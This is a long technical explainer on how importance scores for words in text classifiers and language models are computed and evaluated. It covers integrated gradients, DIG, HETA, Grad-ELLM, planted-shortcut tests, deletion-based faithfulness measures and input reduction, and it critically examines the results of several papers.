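This holds because the slope of f along the path is the sum of each entry's gradient times the rate at which that entry changes, and adding up the slope over the whole path gives the total change in f. The documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, credits the proof to the paper *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

Completeness rules out impossible totals like the 1.37 that leave-one-out gave for the four words of "not a bad film". If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 for the baseline and 0.90 for the review, the scores from integrated gradients must add up to 0.40. But the scores can add up correctly without showing how the words work together. At a = b = 1 with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 for both min(1, a + b) and (a + b)/2. Removing one word lowers the output of (a + b)/2 from 1 to 0.5 but doesn't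 change the output of min(1, a + b).

#### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the output for the text and the output for a baseline among the words, so the scores depend on the baseline as well as the text. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the output is already 1 at the start of the path, and both words score 0.

For text, the usual baselines are zero vectors, padding tokens (which fill up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length) and mask tokens. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives zero as the default. ferret uses padding tokens but keeps the usual markers at the start and end. These markers are the same in the baseline and the real text, so x_j − x′_j is zero and they always score 0. Any ordinary word whose embedding was the same as the baseline's would also score 0.

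A good baseline should also get a neutral output from the classifier, but this is not guaranteed. If a sentiment classifier gives a row of padding tokens a 0.95 probability of "positive" and a review a probability of 0.90, the review's scores must add up to −0.05, even though the classifier calls the review positive. The scores would correctly explain why the review is less positive than the padding tokens, but few readers of a saliency map would understand them that way. The baseline's output is therefore worth checking before interpreting any scores.

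Pramanik and colleagues argue that integrated gradients can fail when the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in a flat region. Their example is f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The output is 0 along the entire path, so both scores are 0, yet moving the input to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1. This shows that the scores don't predict what would happen at other inputs, but it doesn't show an error in the scores, because they account only for the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is 0 here.

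#### The number of steps

Software can't compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradients at a limited number of points. With five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the two-word example has a gradient of 1 at two points and 0 at three, so each word scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 evenly spaced points, the total is 0.98.

Captum uses 50 steps by default and places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for choosing points and weights so that a sum approximates an integral. The Learning Interpretability Tool allows between 5 and 100 steps. Captum can also report the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is large, the analyst needs more steps. A small gap suggests that the scores were computed accurately, although errors in different words' scores can cancel. It is not evidence that the baseline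 was a sensible choice.

Each step of integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass. Huang and Chan used 16 steps to save memory and time, and the method took 6.45 seconds per review, about ten times as long as gradient-times-input. Captum's default of 50 steps takes 100 passes, more than leave-one-out needs for any text of fewer than 99 words. The usual argument that gradients take less compute therefore doesn't apply to integrated gradients on single sentences.

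In Captum and ferret, an analyst can also turn off the multiplication by x_j − x′_j. The result is then an average gradient, and completeness no longer holds.

### Points between words

The method was not designed specifically for language. Text consists of discrete tokens, which Sun and colleagues consider the main obstacle to using methods from image research. The point halfway between a photograph and a black image is a darker photograph, but the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token is usually not the embedding of any word. A classifier is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients at such points may be weak evidence of how it handles language.

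Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to solve this by bending the path so that it passes close to real words. The method, known as DIG, builds the path backwards from the real word to the baseline:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding space, find an "anchor" word for the next step.
2. Check each entry of the anchor's embedding. Keep the entry if it lies between the current word's value and the baseline's value.
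3. Replace every other entry with a value one small step from the current word towards the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Continue the search from the anchor until the path has the required number of points.

For example, let the word be at (4, 4), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 5), with four steps. The anchor's first entry, 3, lies between 4 and 0, so it stays. Its second entry, 5, lies outside that range, so the method replaces it with 4 − 4/4 = 3. The path then goes through (3, 3), near the anchor but not on it. This correction makes each entry move steadily towards the baseline, which Sanyal and Ren require for their approximation of the integral.

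Sanyal and Ren tried two ways to choose the anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and the "max-count" version picks the one with the most entries already in range. In both, the score is the sum of the gradient at each point times the distance to the next. They state that DIG also satisfies completeness. Completeness holds for the exact integral along a continuous path, but a sum over a few large jumps between words can be inaccurate.

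They tested DIG on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, each with three sets of film reviews. The paths did come closer to real words. For DistilBERT on single sentences, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 with integrated gradients to 0.229 with the greedy version and 0.227 with the max-count version. When they removed the highest-scoring fifth of the words, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.310 with the greedy version and 0.248 with integrated gradients.

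Sanyal and Ren report that DIG did better than the other gradient methods on all measures in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but their tables are more mixed. When they kept only the top-scoring fifth of the words in BERT's input, gradient-times-input preserved the prediction better than either version of DIG on all three datasets. For RoBERTa on long reviews, DIG's path was much closer to real words, but integrated gradients did better on all three tests. A path closer to real words evidently does not guarantee better scores. This may be because DIG chooses each word's path separately. At any step, each point may be near a real word, but together those words may not form a sentence that could have appeared in the classifier's training data.

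These models are now several generations old, and today's large language models raise a further question about which output to explain.

### Gradients in large language models

A language model that generates text can act as a classifier if the prompt tells it to answer with a label. Huang and Chan, for example, instruct their models to reply to a film review with only "Positive" or "Negative". The output f is then the logit or log-probability of the next token, and the input gradient works as before. If the answer is longer than one token, each token needs its own scores, because the model's input now includes the tokens it has already generated.

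These models are transformers, in which information moves between words through attention. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes a weight for every position it has access to, then takes a weighted sum of vectors called values. When the model generates text, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. Two methods from 2026 combine attention with derivatives in different ways.

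#### HETA and the second-order term

Pramanik and colleagues' method, HETA, replaces the gradient with second derivatives. Its score for token i is

score_i = M_i × (β S_i + γ K_i)

with both β and γ set to 0.5. M_i measures how much information can flow from the token to the predicted one. It follows the attention weights through all the layers, takes account of the size of the value vectors, and is scaled so that the figures for all tokens add up to 1. S_i is the second-order term, a measure of the curvature of the log-probability around the token's embedding. K_i is a form of deletion score. To compute it, the software masks the token and measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and has no sign.

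The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, is too large to compute directly. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it has more than 4 trillion entries. HETA instead multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s, which software can do without writing out the table. To score a token, it adds up the absolute values of the result for that token and averages over several random vectors. Other shortcuts include dividing the text into overlapping windows and, for a model with 70 billion parameters, using only the last six layers.

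Pramanik and colleagues introduce curvature because a gradient can be zero where a larger change would still affect the output. But curvature can be zero in the same places. Their function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) is flat around (0, 0), so its second derivatives there are also 0. They also discuss a smooth version, whose gradient and curvature are both tiny in the nearly flat region. In such cases, any credit for the word has to come from the masking term.

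The description of the second-order term is also inconsistent. In the appendix, S_i includes all second derivatives that involve the token, even those that also involve another token. The formula in the main text includes only second derivatives within the token's own embedding. The difference matters when words interact. If the output is a × b, the second derivatives for a alone and b alone are both 0, but the mixed derivative is 1. The main text's formula would miss this interaction entirely, even though Pramanik and colleagues list interactions among the effects that curvature captures.

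Unlike gradient-times-input, HETA can't show that a word counted against the answer, because its scores are never negative, and it needs an extra run for each token to compute the masking term. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more time and memory and is less efficient on long texts. The attention term multiplies the other two, so a token scores low if little attention flows from it, even when masking it changes the prediction considerably. Pramanik and colleagues caution that attention weights show where a model attends, not what affects its output. HETA still outscored nine other methods in their tests.

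#### Grad-ELLM and the attention layer

Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, keeps the first derivative but takes it inside the network. In an attention layer, the output at the last position is a weighted sum of value vectors, o = Σ_i λ_i v_i, where v_i is now the value vector of token i and λ_i its weight. The method computes w, the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to o. The token's score in that layer is

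H_i = max(0, λ_i (w · v_i))

Apart from taking the maximum with zero, this is gradient-times-input applied to the output of the attention layer. The dot product of w and o is the sum of λ_i (w · v_i) over all tokens, so each token contributes one term. For example, suppose w is (2, −1) and two tokens have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) and weights 0.6 and 0.4. Their terms are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. The first token scores 1.2. The second scores 0 because the method discards negative values to focus on tokens that support the output. A word that counts strongly against the prediction therefore gets the same score as a word that has no effect.

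In practice, Grad-ELLM replaces the model's attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, with the similarity scores from which the model computes them. It rescales these scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. This spreads the importance over more words, but the parts no longer add up to the dot product of w and o, and the token with the lowest similarity always scores 0 in that layer.

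Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores from a number of layers, which Huang and Chan choose for each model and dataset according to how well the scores do in their tests. Scores from later layers are harder to assign to single words because the vector at the position of "positive" by then also contains information from earlier words such as "little". The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights on other words. An ordinary input gradient includes that effect because the backward pass continues through the attention weights to the embeddings.

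Grad-ELLM takes 0.32 seconds per review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about half as long as gradient-times-input. Huang and Chan illustrate it with a long negative review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase among the top 10% of tokens, while other methods tended to pick out only "positive" or a neighbouring word. The whole phrase is a more convincing reason for a negative prediction, but the saliency map shows only that all three words scored highly, not that the model used "little" to reverse "positive".

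## Testing whether the scores match the model

Different methods can give one word very different scores for the same prediction. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a BERT classifier judges the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. The word "eastwood" has the highest score in the sentence by the L2 norm of its gradient, the lowest by gradient-times-input and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with good or bad reviews couldn't tell from these scores whether the sentence supports the suspicion.

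In the paper, LIME also gave "eastwood" the lowest score. A blog post of the same title by two members of the team, Filippova and Ebert (2022), lists LIME's score for the word as middling. LIME removes words at random, which may explain the difference.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. For example, a word can have both the highest gradient norm and the lowest gradient-times-input score, because the lowest score on a signed scale can be a large negative number. To find out which scores to trust, a developer needs a prediction for which the important words are already known, since comparing the scores with each other can't show which are right.

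### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues create such predictions by teaching a model a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but would fail on slightly different data. Real classifiers also learn shortcuts. Some sentiment models largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The test has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that fixes the label.
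2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the training data, and build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets almost every text in the new test set right and that the control model does no better than chance.
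5. Score the words of the test texts with each method.
6. Measure how close the planted words come to the top of each ranking.

The planted words are invented, so the original data can't contain counterexamples to the rule. Filippova and Ebert call them "zeroa" and "onea". The three types of shortcut are:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "zeroa" means class 0 and "onea" means class 1 |
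| Token in context | The same, but only if a further planted word is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | If both words are present, the one that comes first gives the class |

Under the ordered-pair shortcut, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled 0, although the review is favourable. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1, because it contains only one of the planted words. For both two-word shortcuts, the researchers added only one of the two words to some training texts without changing the labels, so that neither word alone would predict the label.

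They applied each shortcut to three datasets: SST2, film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens; IMDB, film reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. This gave nine mixed datasets, each 20% larger than the original. On each one they trained a BERT model and an LSTM (a recurrent network) that read the text in both directions.

The models learned the shortcuts almost perfectly. Accuracy on the new test sets was at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM, while the control models all scored 50%. The control result shows that nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so a model with nearly 100% accuracy must be using the planted words. Learning the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

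In a balanced dataset, the inserted label agrees with the review's own sentiment about half the time. When they agree, the model has two reasons to make the same prediction, and the planted words may matter less. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always reversed the original label, and the results were very similar.

#### Precision and rank

Two measures describe how well a ranking recovers the planted words. If the shortcut has k words, precision@k for one text is

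precision@k = (number of planted words among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

and the researchers average this over all the test texts. The rank of a text is the number of tokens one has to read, from the top of the ranking, to find every planted word. The mean rank is the average over the test texts. (The printed formula for the mean rank subtracts the two sets of words in the wrong order, but the description in words is clear.)

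If a method ranks one word of an ordered pair first and the other ninth, precision@2 is 0.5 and the rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. A random ranking of 20 tokens has an expected precision of 0.05 for a single planted word and 0.1 for a pair.

### Which methods found the planted words

The table gives the range of precision for each shortcut across the three datasets. Integrated gradients used the logit, with a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

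| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
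| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method. Its precision was 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine datasets and lowest, at 0.87, for the token in context on the long IMDB reviews. The choice between the L1 and L2 norm made no difference. The norm's strong performance was surprising because other researchers had dismissed it as unsuitable for lacking a sign.

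On the LSTM, the results were almost reversed. Gradient-times-input found every single planted word, while the gradient norm usually found only one word of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the model's gradients less noisy, but they did not test this explanation.

On IMDB, gradient-times-input on the LSTM had a precision of 1.00 for the simple single-token shortcut but only 0.35 for the harder token-in-context shortcut. The mean rank for the harder shortcut was 212 in reviews of roughly 200 tokens, so one of the two planted words was typically near the bottom of the list.

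#### Words at the bottom of the ranking

The mean ranks also suggest why gradient-times-input did so badly on BERT. For single tokens on SST2, its precision was 0.29 and its mean rank was 17. The planted word ranked first in 29% of the texts, so its average rank in the rest was (17 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 24. Sentences averaged only 20 tokens, so in those texts the word must usually have been last or nearly last.

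In a signed ranking, the word with the most negative score comes last. So gradient-times-input seems to have singled out the planted word in most sentences, but often with the wrong sign, as if the word counted against the class it had in fact decided. The same calculation for the mean of the gradient, which had a precision of 0.41 and a mean rank of 12, puts the missed words at about 20th place. The norm avoids this error because it discards the sign. Ranking words by the absolute value of gradient-times-input might have recovered many of the planted words it missed.

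Rank can also make low precision look less serious. On the toxic comments, the L2 norm ranked the LSTM's single planted word first only 37% of the time, but the word's mean rank was 2, so anyone who looked at the top few words would usually have seen it.

#### The effect of small choices

The precision of integrated gradients on BERT depended strongly on the baseline. For the ordered pair on SST2, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* reports a precision of 0.71 with mask tokens, 0.31 with zero vectors and 0.14 with padding tokens, which are ferret's default. With zero vectors, precision was the same as for gradient-times-input on all nine datasets, so averaging over the path did not improve it. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 also made little difference.

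The choice between the logit and the probability mattered for integrated gradients but hardly at all for the other gradient methods. In a classifier with two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit. This factor is the same for every word in the text, so the ranking can't change. Integrated gradients, however, adds up gradients from many points with different values of p, so its ranking can change. For single tokens in the toxic comments, its precision on BERT fell from 0.69 with the logit to 0.28 with the probability.

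LIME needed about 1,000 altered texts to work well on long reviews. For the ordered pair on IMDB, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 texts to 0.70 with 1,000, but using 3,000 raised it only to 0.71. LIME generally did better replacing words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, possibly because these classifiers had seen the unknown-word token during training.

Choices like these can change a study's result. Bastings and colleagues report that Pezeshkpour and colleagues recovered a single-token shortcut on SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time, and they attribute this to the mean gradient. That can be only part of the explanation, since the mean gradient reached 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

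#### How far the results apply

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of words. There is little evidence for a broader recommendation, because each result comes from a single run of a single trained model, all the texts are in English, and the classifiers have only two classes. The study also didn't test leave-one-out. BERT and LSTMs are now old models, and Filippova and Ebert stress that a method that works for one model may not work for another.

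The two-word shortcuts also rest on a stronger assumption than the single-token one, that both words push the output towards the predicted class. Nearly perfect accuracy shows only that the model uses both words. In the token-in-context shortcut, the context word is the same for both classes and might only determine whether the other word affects the output, so a signed method that gives it a low score isn't necessarily wrong. Even a perfect ranking of an ordered pair would show only that both words matter, not that their order does.

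### Making the planted feature necessary

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the model may do just as well with the features already in the data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier test that paired pictures of dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. The earlier researchers had assumed that a model must rely on the background, but Zhou and colleagues trained a model that was highly accurate using only the animals.

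They solve this by randomly reassigning the original labels. With two classes, each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. They then plant a feature that matches the new labels. A model that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, so any model with an accuracy well above that limit must be using it. At r = 0.5, the original content is useless for predicting the new labels. Unlike Bastings and colleagues' method, this changes the whole dataset, so the model no longer has to do the original task as well.

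Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a model can use the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model may classify an image as negative because the top edge is blank, and a high score for the top edge would then be correct. They therefore count scores in every place where a watermark could occur. A text classifier could likewise learn to predict a class from the absence of a word. Importance scores can't show this directly, because only words in the text receive scores.

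Instead of ranks, they measure the share of the total score that falls on the planted region F:

Attr%(F) = (sum of |s_i| over the features in F) / (sum of |s_i| over all features)

If a model relies only on the planted regions, their share of the total score should be close to 100%. Researchers trained 100 image classifiers with r = 0.5 and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which treats features as players in a game and divides the model's output among them. When the planted regions covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave them 69% of the score on average, compared with 40% for an even spread. These results are for images, and the share is a stricter measure than precision because small scores on many irrelevant features add up.

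### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Testing with planted shortcuts requires training a new model, so it can't directly check the scores for a classifier already in use. Researchers more often delete the highest-scoring words and check whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two widely used measures in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for evaluating rationales. A rationale is a set of words offered as the basis for a prediction.

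Let x be the text, r the rationale and p the classifier's probability for the class that it predicted from the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's confidence drops sharply when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same confidence as the full text. Suppose the rationale for "not a bad film" is "not" and "bad", and the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full text, 0.55 for "a film" and 0.85 for "not bad". Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the rationale does well on both measures. Sufficiency is negative if the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

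DeYoung and colleagues first turn importance scores into a rationale by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset. They also average the measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that the results depend less on one cut-off. For a text of average length in e-SNLI, which is 16 tokens, the top 1% and the top 5% each amount to less than one token.

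They compared gradients, LIME and attention weights, using a BERT-based model on five datasets and a simpler recurrent model on two with very long texts. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven. On e-SNLI its comprehensiveness was 0.437, against 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. Attention weights best matched the words people had marked on five datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. Attention weights can therefore be plausible without being particularly faithful, at least by this measure.

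#### Why deletion tests favour deletion scores

LIME's success is less impressive than it looks, because LIME is itself fitted to the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed. The test then removes words and checks the outputs. For leave-one-out the overlap is complete when the rationale is a single word w:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without w)

When a comprehensiveness test removes only the word w, its result is the leave-one-out score of w, provided that the test uses the same output and removes words in the same way. No other method can then score higher than leave-one-out. This isn't guaranteed when the test removes more words, because words can interact, but the test still measures the kind of effect that leave-one-out was built to find. The original evaluation of input marginalization had a similar bias.

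Deletion tests are still useful for finding which words change the classifier's output when removed. They are a poor way to compare methods that define importance differently, and, like deletion scores, they have the problem that removing words can produce unnatural inputs.

Redundant words distort deletion tests as well as deletion scores. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test that removes one word at a time will make the first of two redundant words look useless. In the earlier example of a review with both "superb" and "delightful", a rationale of "superb" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as for "the". Sufficiency distinguishes them, because the model predicts "positive" from "superb" alone but not from "the" alone, so the two measures need to be read together.

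Some researchers remove the highest-scoring features and then retrain the classifier so that it can adapt to incomplete inputs. Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If the original model used only one feature and a second is just as predictive, a model retrained without the first will be just as accurate. The test would then count the first feature's high score as wrong, even though it was correct for the original model.

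### How much text the scores keep

ERASER's measures use only how the scores rank the words, so they don't test whether a word with a score of 0.9 is much more important than one with 0.3. Two later measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, use the scores as probabilities. In Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of keeping its embedding and a 10% chance of having it set to zero. Soft-NC reverses these chances, so it tends to zero the embeddings of high-scoring words.

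The measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. If D is the distance for the altered text and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero, then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

where each D comes from the corresponding way of altering the text. Higher is better for both.

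Huang and Chan point out that this procedure is flawed because it favors methods with generally high scores. The expected number of words kept in the Soft-NS test is the sum of the scores, so these methods keep more of the text. Keeping more words usually brings the model's output closer to its output on the full text, which makes a method look more faithful even if its scores don't identify the words that matter.

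Huang and Chan's figures for IMDb reviews and a Llama model show the problem. Random scores kept an expected 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than all six established methods, which kept between 8 and 21 words and scored between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words. The objection doesn't apply to ERASER's measures in their original form, since these remove the same number of words for every method.

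#### Equalising the amount of text

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise all the scores for a text to a power α, chosen so that the average of the results is π:

(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose a two-word text has scores of 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and the target is 0.7. Taking α = 0.5 gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The order of the words stays the same. The researchers repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

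The correction is limited when many scores are exactly 0, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If half the words in a text score 0, no positive α can bring the average above 0.5. This could affect methods that set negative scores to zero, as Grad-ELLM does within each layer.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested, Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), as one would hope. No method was clearly the best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC on both models, but on one it scored 0.520 against 0.517 for the runner-up. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887 only because it scored 2.398 on one question-answering dataset, BoolQ. (Soft-NC can exceed 1 if the altered text moves the output further than an all-zero input does.) Over the other four datasets Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly less than raw attention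 and Value Zeroing, which both averaged 0.57.

Random scores also had the highest corrected Soft-NC of all the methods on SST2 for one of the two models. Huang and Chan report that the methods they tested generally did better than random only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

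### Comparisons on large language models

Huang and Chan's study is one of several from 2026 that compare methods on large language models to promote a new one. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is another, and presents a method of the same name, LTP. LTP starts from the vector that represents the answer token at the model's output and passes it backwards through a simplified, linear version of each layer. It then scores each word by comparing the result with the word's embedding. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

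Their test sets the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and records the probability of the correct next token. They call this probability disruption, and it should be low. They also record the probability when only the highest-scoring tokens are kept. They call this recovery, and it should be high. The table shows recovery minus disruption for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each summarised over different numbers of tokens. Known 1000 consists of factual statements to complete, and SQuAD consists of questions about a passage.

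| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random on both SQuAD and IMDb. It succeeded on BERT, but both the model and the test were different. Finding a planted word requires only that the word stand out, while disruption and recovery depend on whether the word supports the correct answer. An unsigned gradient score can rank a word highest even if it counts against that answer. Determining whether the model or the test explains the difference would require repeating the planted-shortcut test on a Llama model.

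LTP's advantage also varies, from large on IMDb to small on SQuAD, where averaging the attention weights came within 2.4 points. On IMDb, removing words had little effect whichever method chose them. The disruption figure was 84.44 for random scores and still 69.34 for LTP. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in long reviews, which could explain why removing some words rarely changes the answer.

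Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA, their method based on second derivatives, on four language models using Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Huang and Chan's objection applies to both measures, so it isn't clear how much of HETA's lead comes from better scores rather than from a different amount of retained text.

Another of Pramanik and colleagues' tests is more like a planted shortcut. They built 2,000 paragraphs by joining a piece of a story to a science passage that answers a question, and measured whether the scores fell on the science passage. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the relevant words. The measure adds up the scores of the marked words in the science passage and subtracts those in the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, while the best of the other methods, ReAgent, scored between 3.35 and 3.78.

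These numbers don't fit the stated definition. Pramanik and colleagues normalise the scores to sum to 1 over the paragraph, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its result could not exceed 1. They must have used some other scale, so we can't interpret the size of the differences. The test also has no counterpart to the control model. A language model might answer a question about photosynthesis from general knowledge, without relying on the passage at all.

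In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) compare their method with integrated gradients and a version of SHAP on three fine-tuned language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. DMDINTEL identifies patterns in how the model's internal vectors change from one token to the next, and ranks words by how strongly they contribute to those patterns. Joshi and colleagues report that it recovered the "ground truth" words far better than the other two methods.

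The ground truth is GPT-4.1's ranking of the words that mattered most for each label. Two human annotators checked 100 texts from each dataset and largely agreed with it. This shows that the rankings make sense to people, but they were produced without using the three models under test. For a fake news headline about the Kardashians, GPT-4.1 ranked "kardashians" first. If a model had instead learned to recognise fake headlines by their punctuation, a method that faithfully highlighted the punctuation would score badly on this test, while an unfaithful method that highlighted "kardashians" could score well.

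## Removing the low-scoring words until the prediction changes

Deletion tests such as ERASER's remove the words with the highest scores. Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes the words with the lowest scores, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stays the same. In the models they tested, this usually left one or two words that meant little to a human reader, although one would expect it to leave the words that the model needs.

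### The procedure

Input reduction has four steps:

1. Record the class y that the model predicts for the full text.
2. Score each word for y.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on the shorter text.
4. If the model still predicts y, return to step 2 with the shorter text. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

In the invented scores for "not a bad film", "a" has the lowest score, so the procedure removes it first, leaving "not bad film" with a 0.88 probability of "positive". Suppose "film" then has the lowest score, and deleting it leaves "not bad" at 0.85. If deleting either remaining word would change the prediction to "negative", the procedure stops at "not bad", without anyone having to choose a cut-off score.

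It seems reasonable that the model can do without a word that scores near zero, and that the prediction must depend on any word the procedure can't delete. Feng and colleagues expected the remaining words to match those with high leave-one-out scores in the full text.

Scoring by leave-one-out at every step would take up to 55 extra runs for a ten-word text (10 + 9 + … + 1). Feng and colleagues instead used gradient-times-input, which takes less computation, and they report that it selected the same words for deletion.

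Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end when a different order would have allowed more deletions. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several partly reduced texts at once. At each step, it considers deleting any of the b lowest-scoring words, where

b = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

L is the current length of the text and k is the maximum beam size, set to 5. A text of ten words has five candidates for deletion, a text of six words has three, and a text of four words or fewer has one. The aim was to find the shortest possible fragments, so the search favours extreme results.

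### What remained

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to three tasks with paired inputs and shortened only one input of each pair. They shortened the question in both SQuAD, where it is paired with a passage, and VQA, where it is paired with an image. In SNLI, where a model decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), they shortened the hypothesis. The models all processed text with LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced.

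The fragments averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD passage, Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In a stranger example, from SNLI, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly predicted "contradiction". It made the same prediction, with a confidence of 0.706, when only "dancing" remained of the hypothesis, even though the premise says the two people are dancing.

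Feng and colleagues tested whether people could use the fragments, taking 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original questions and another answered the reduced ones. Workers also chose between each fragment and a random cut of the same length, so choosing the fragment 50% of the time would mean no preference.

| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred fragment to random cut (%) |
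|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
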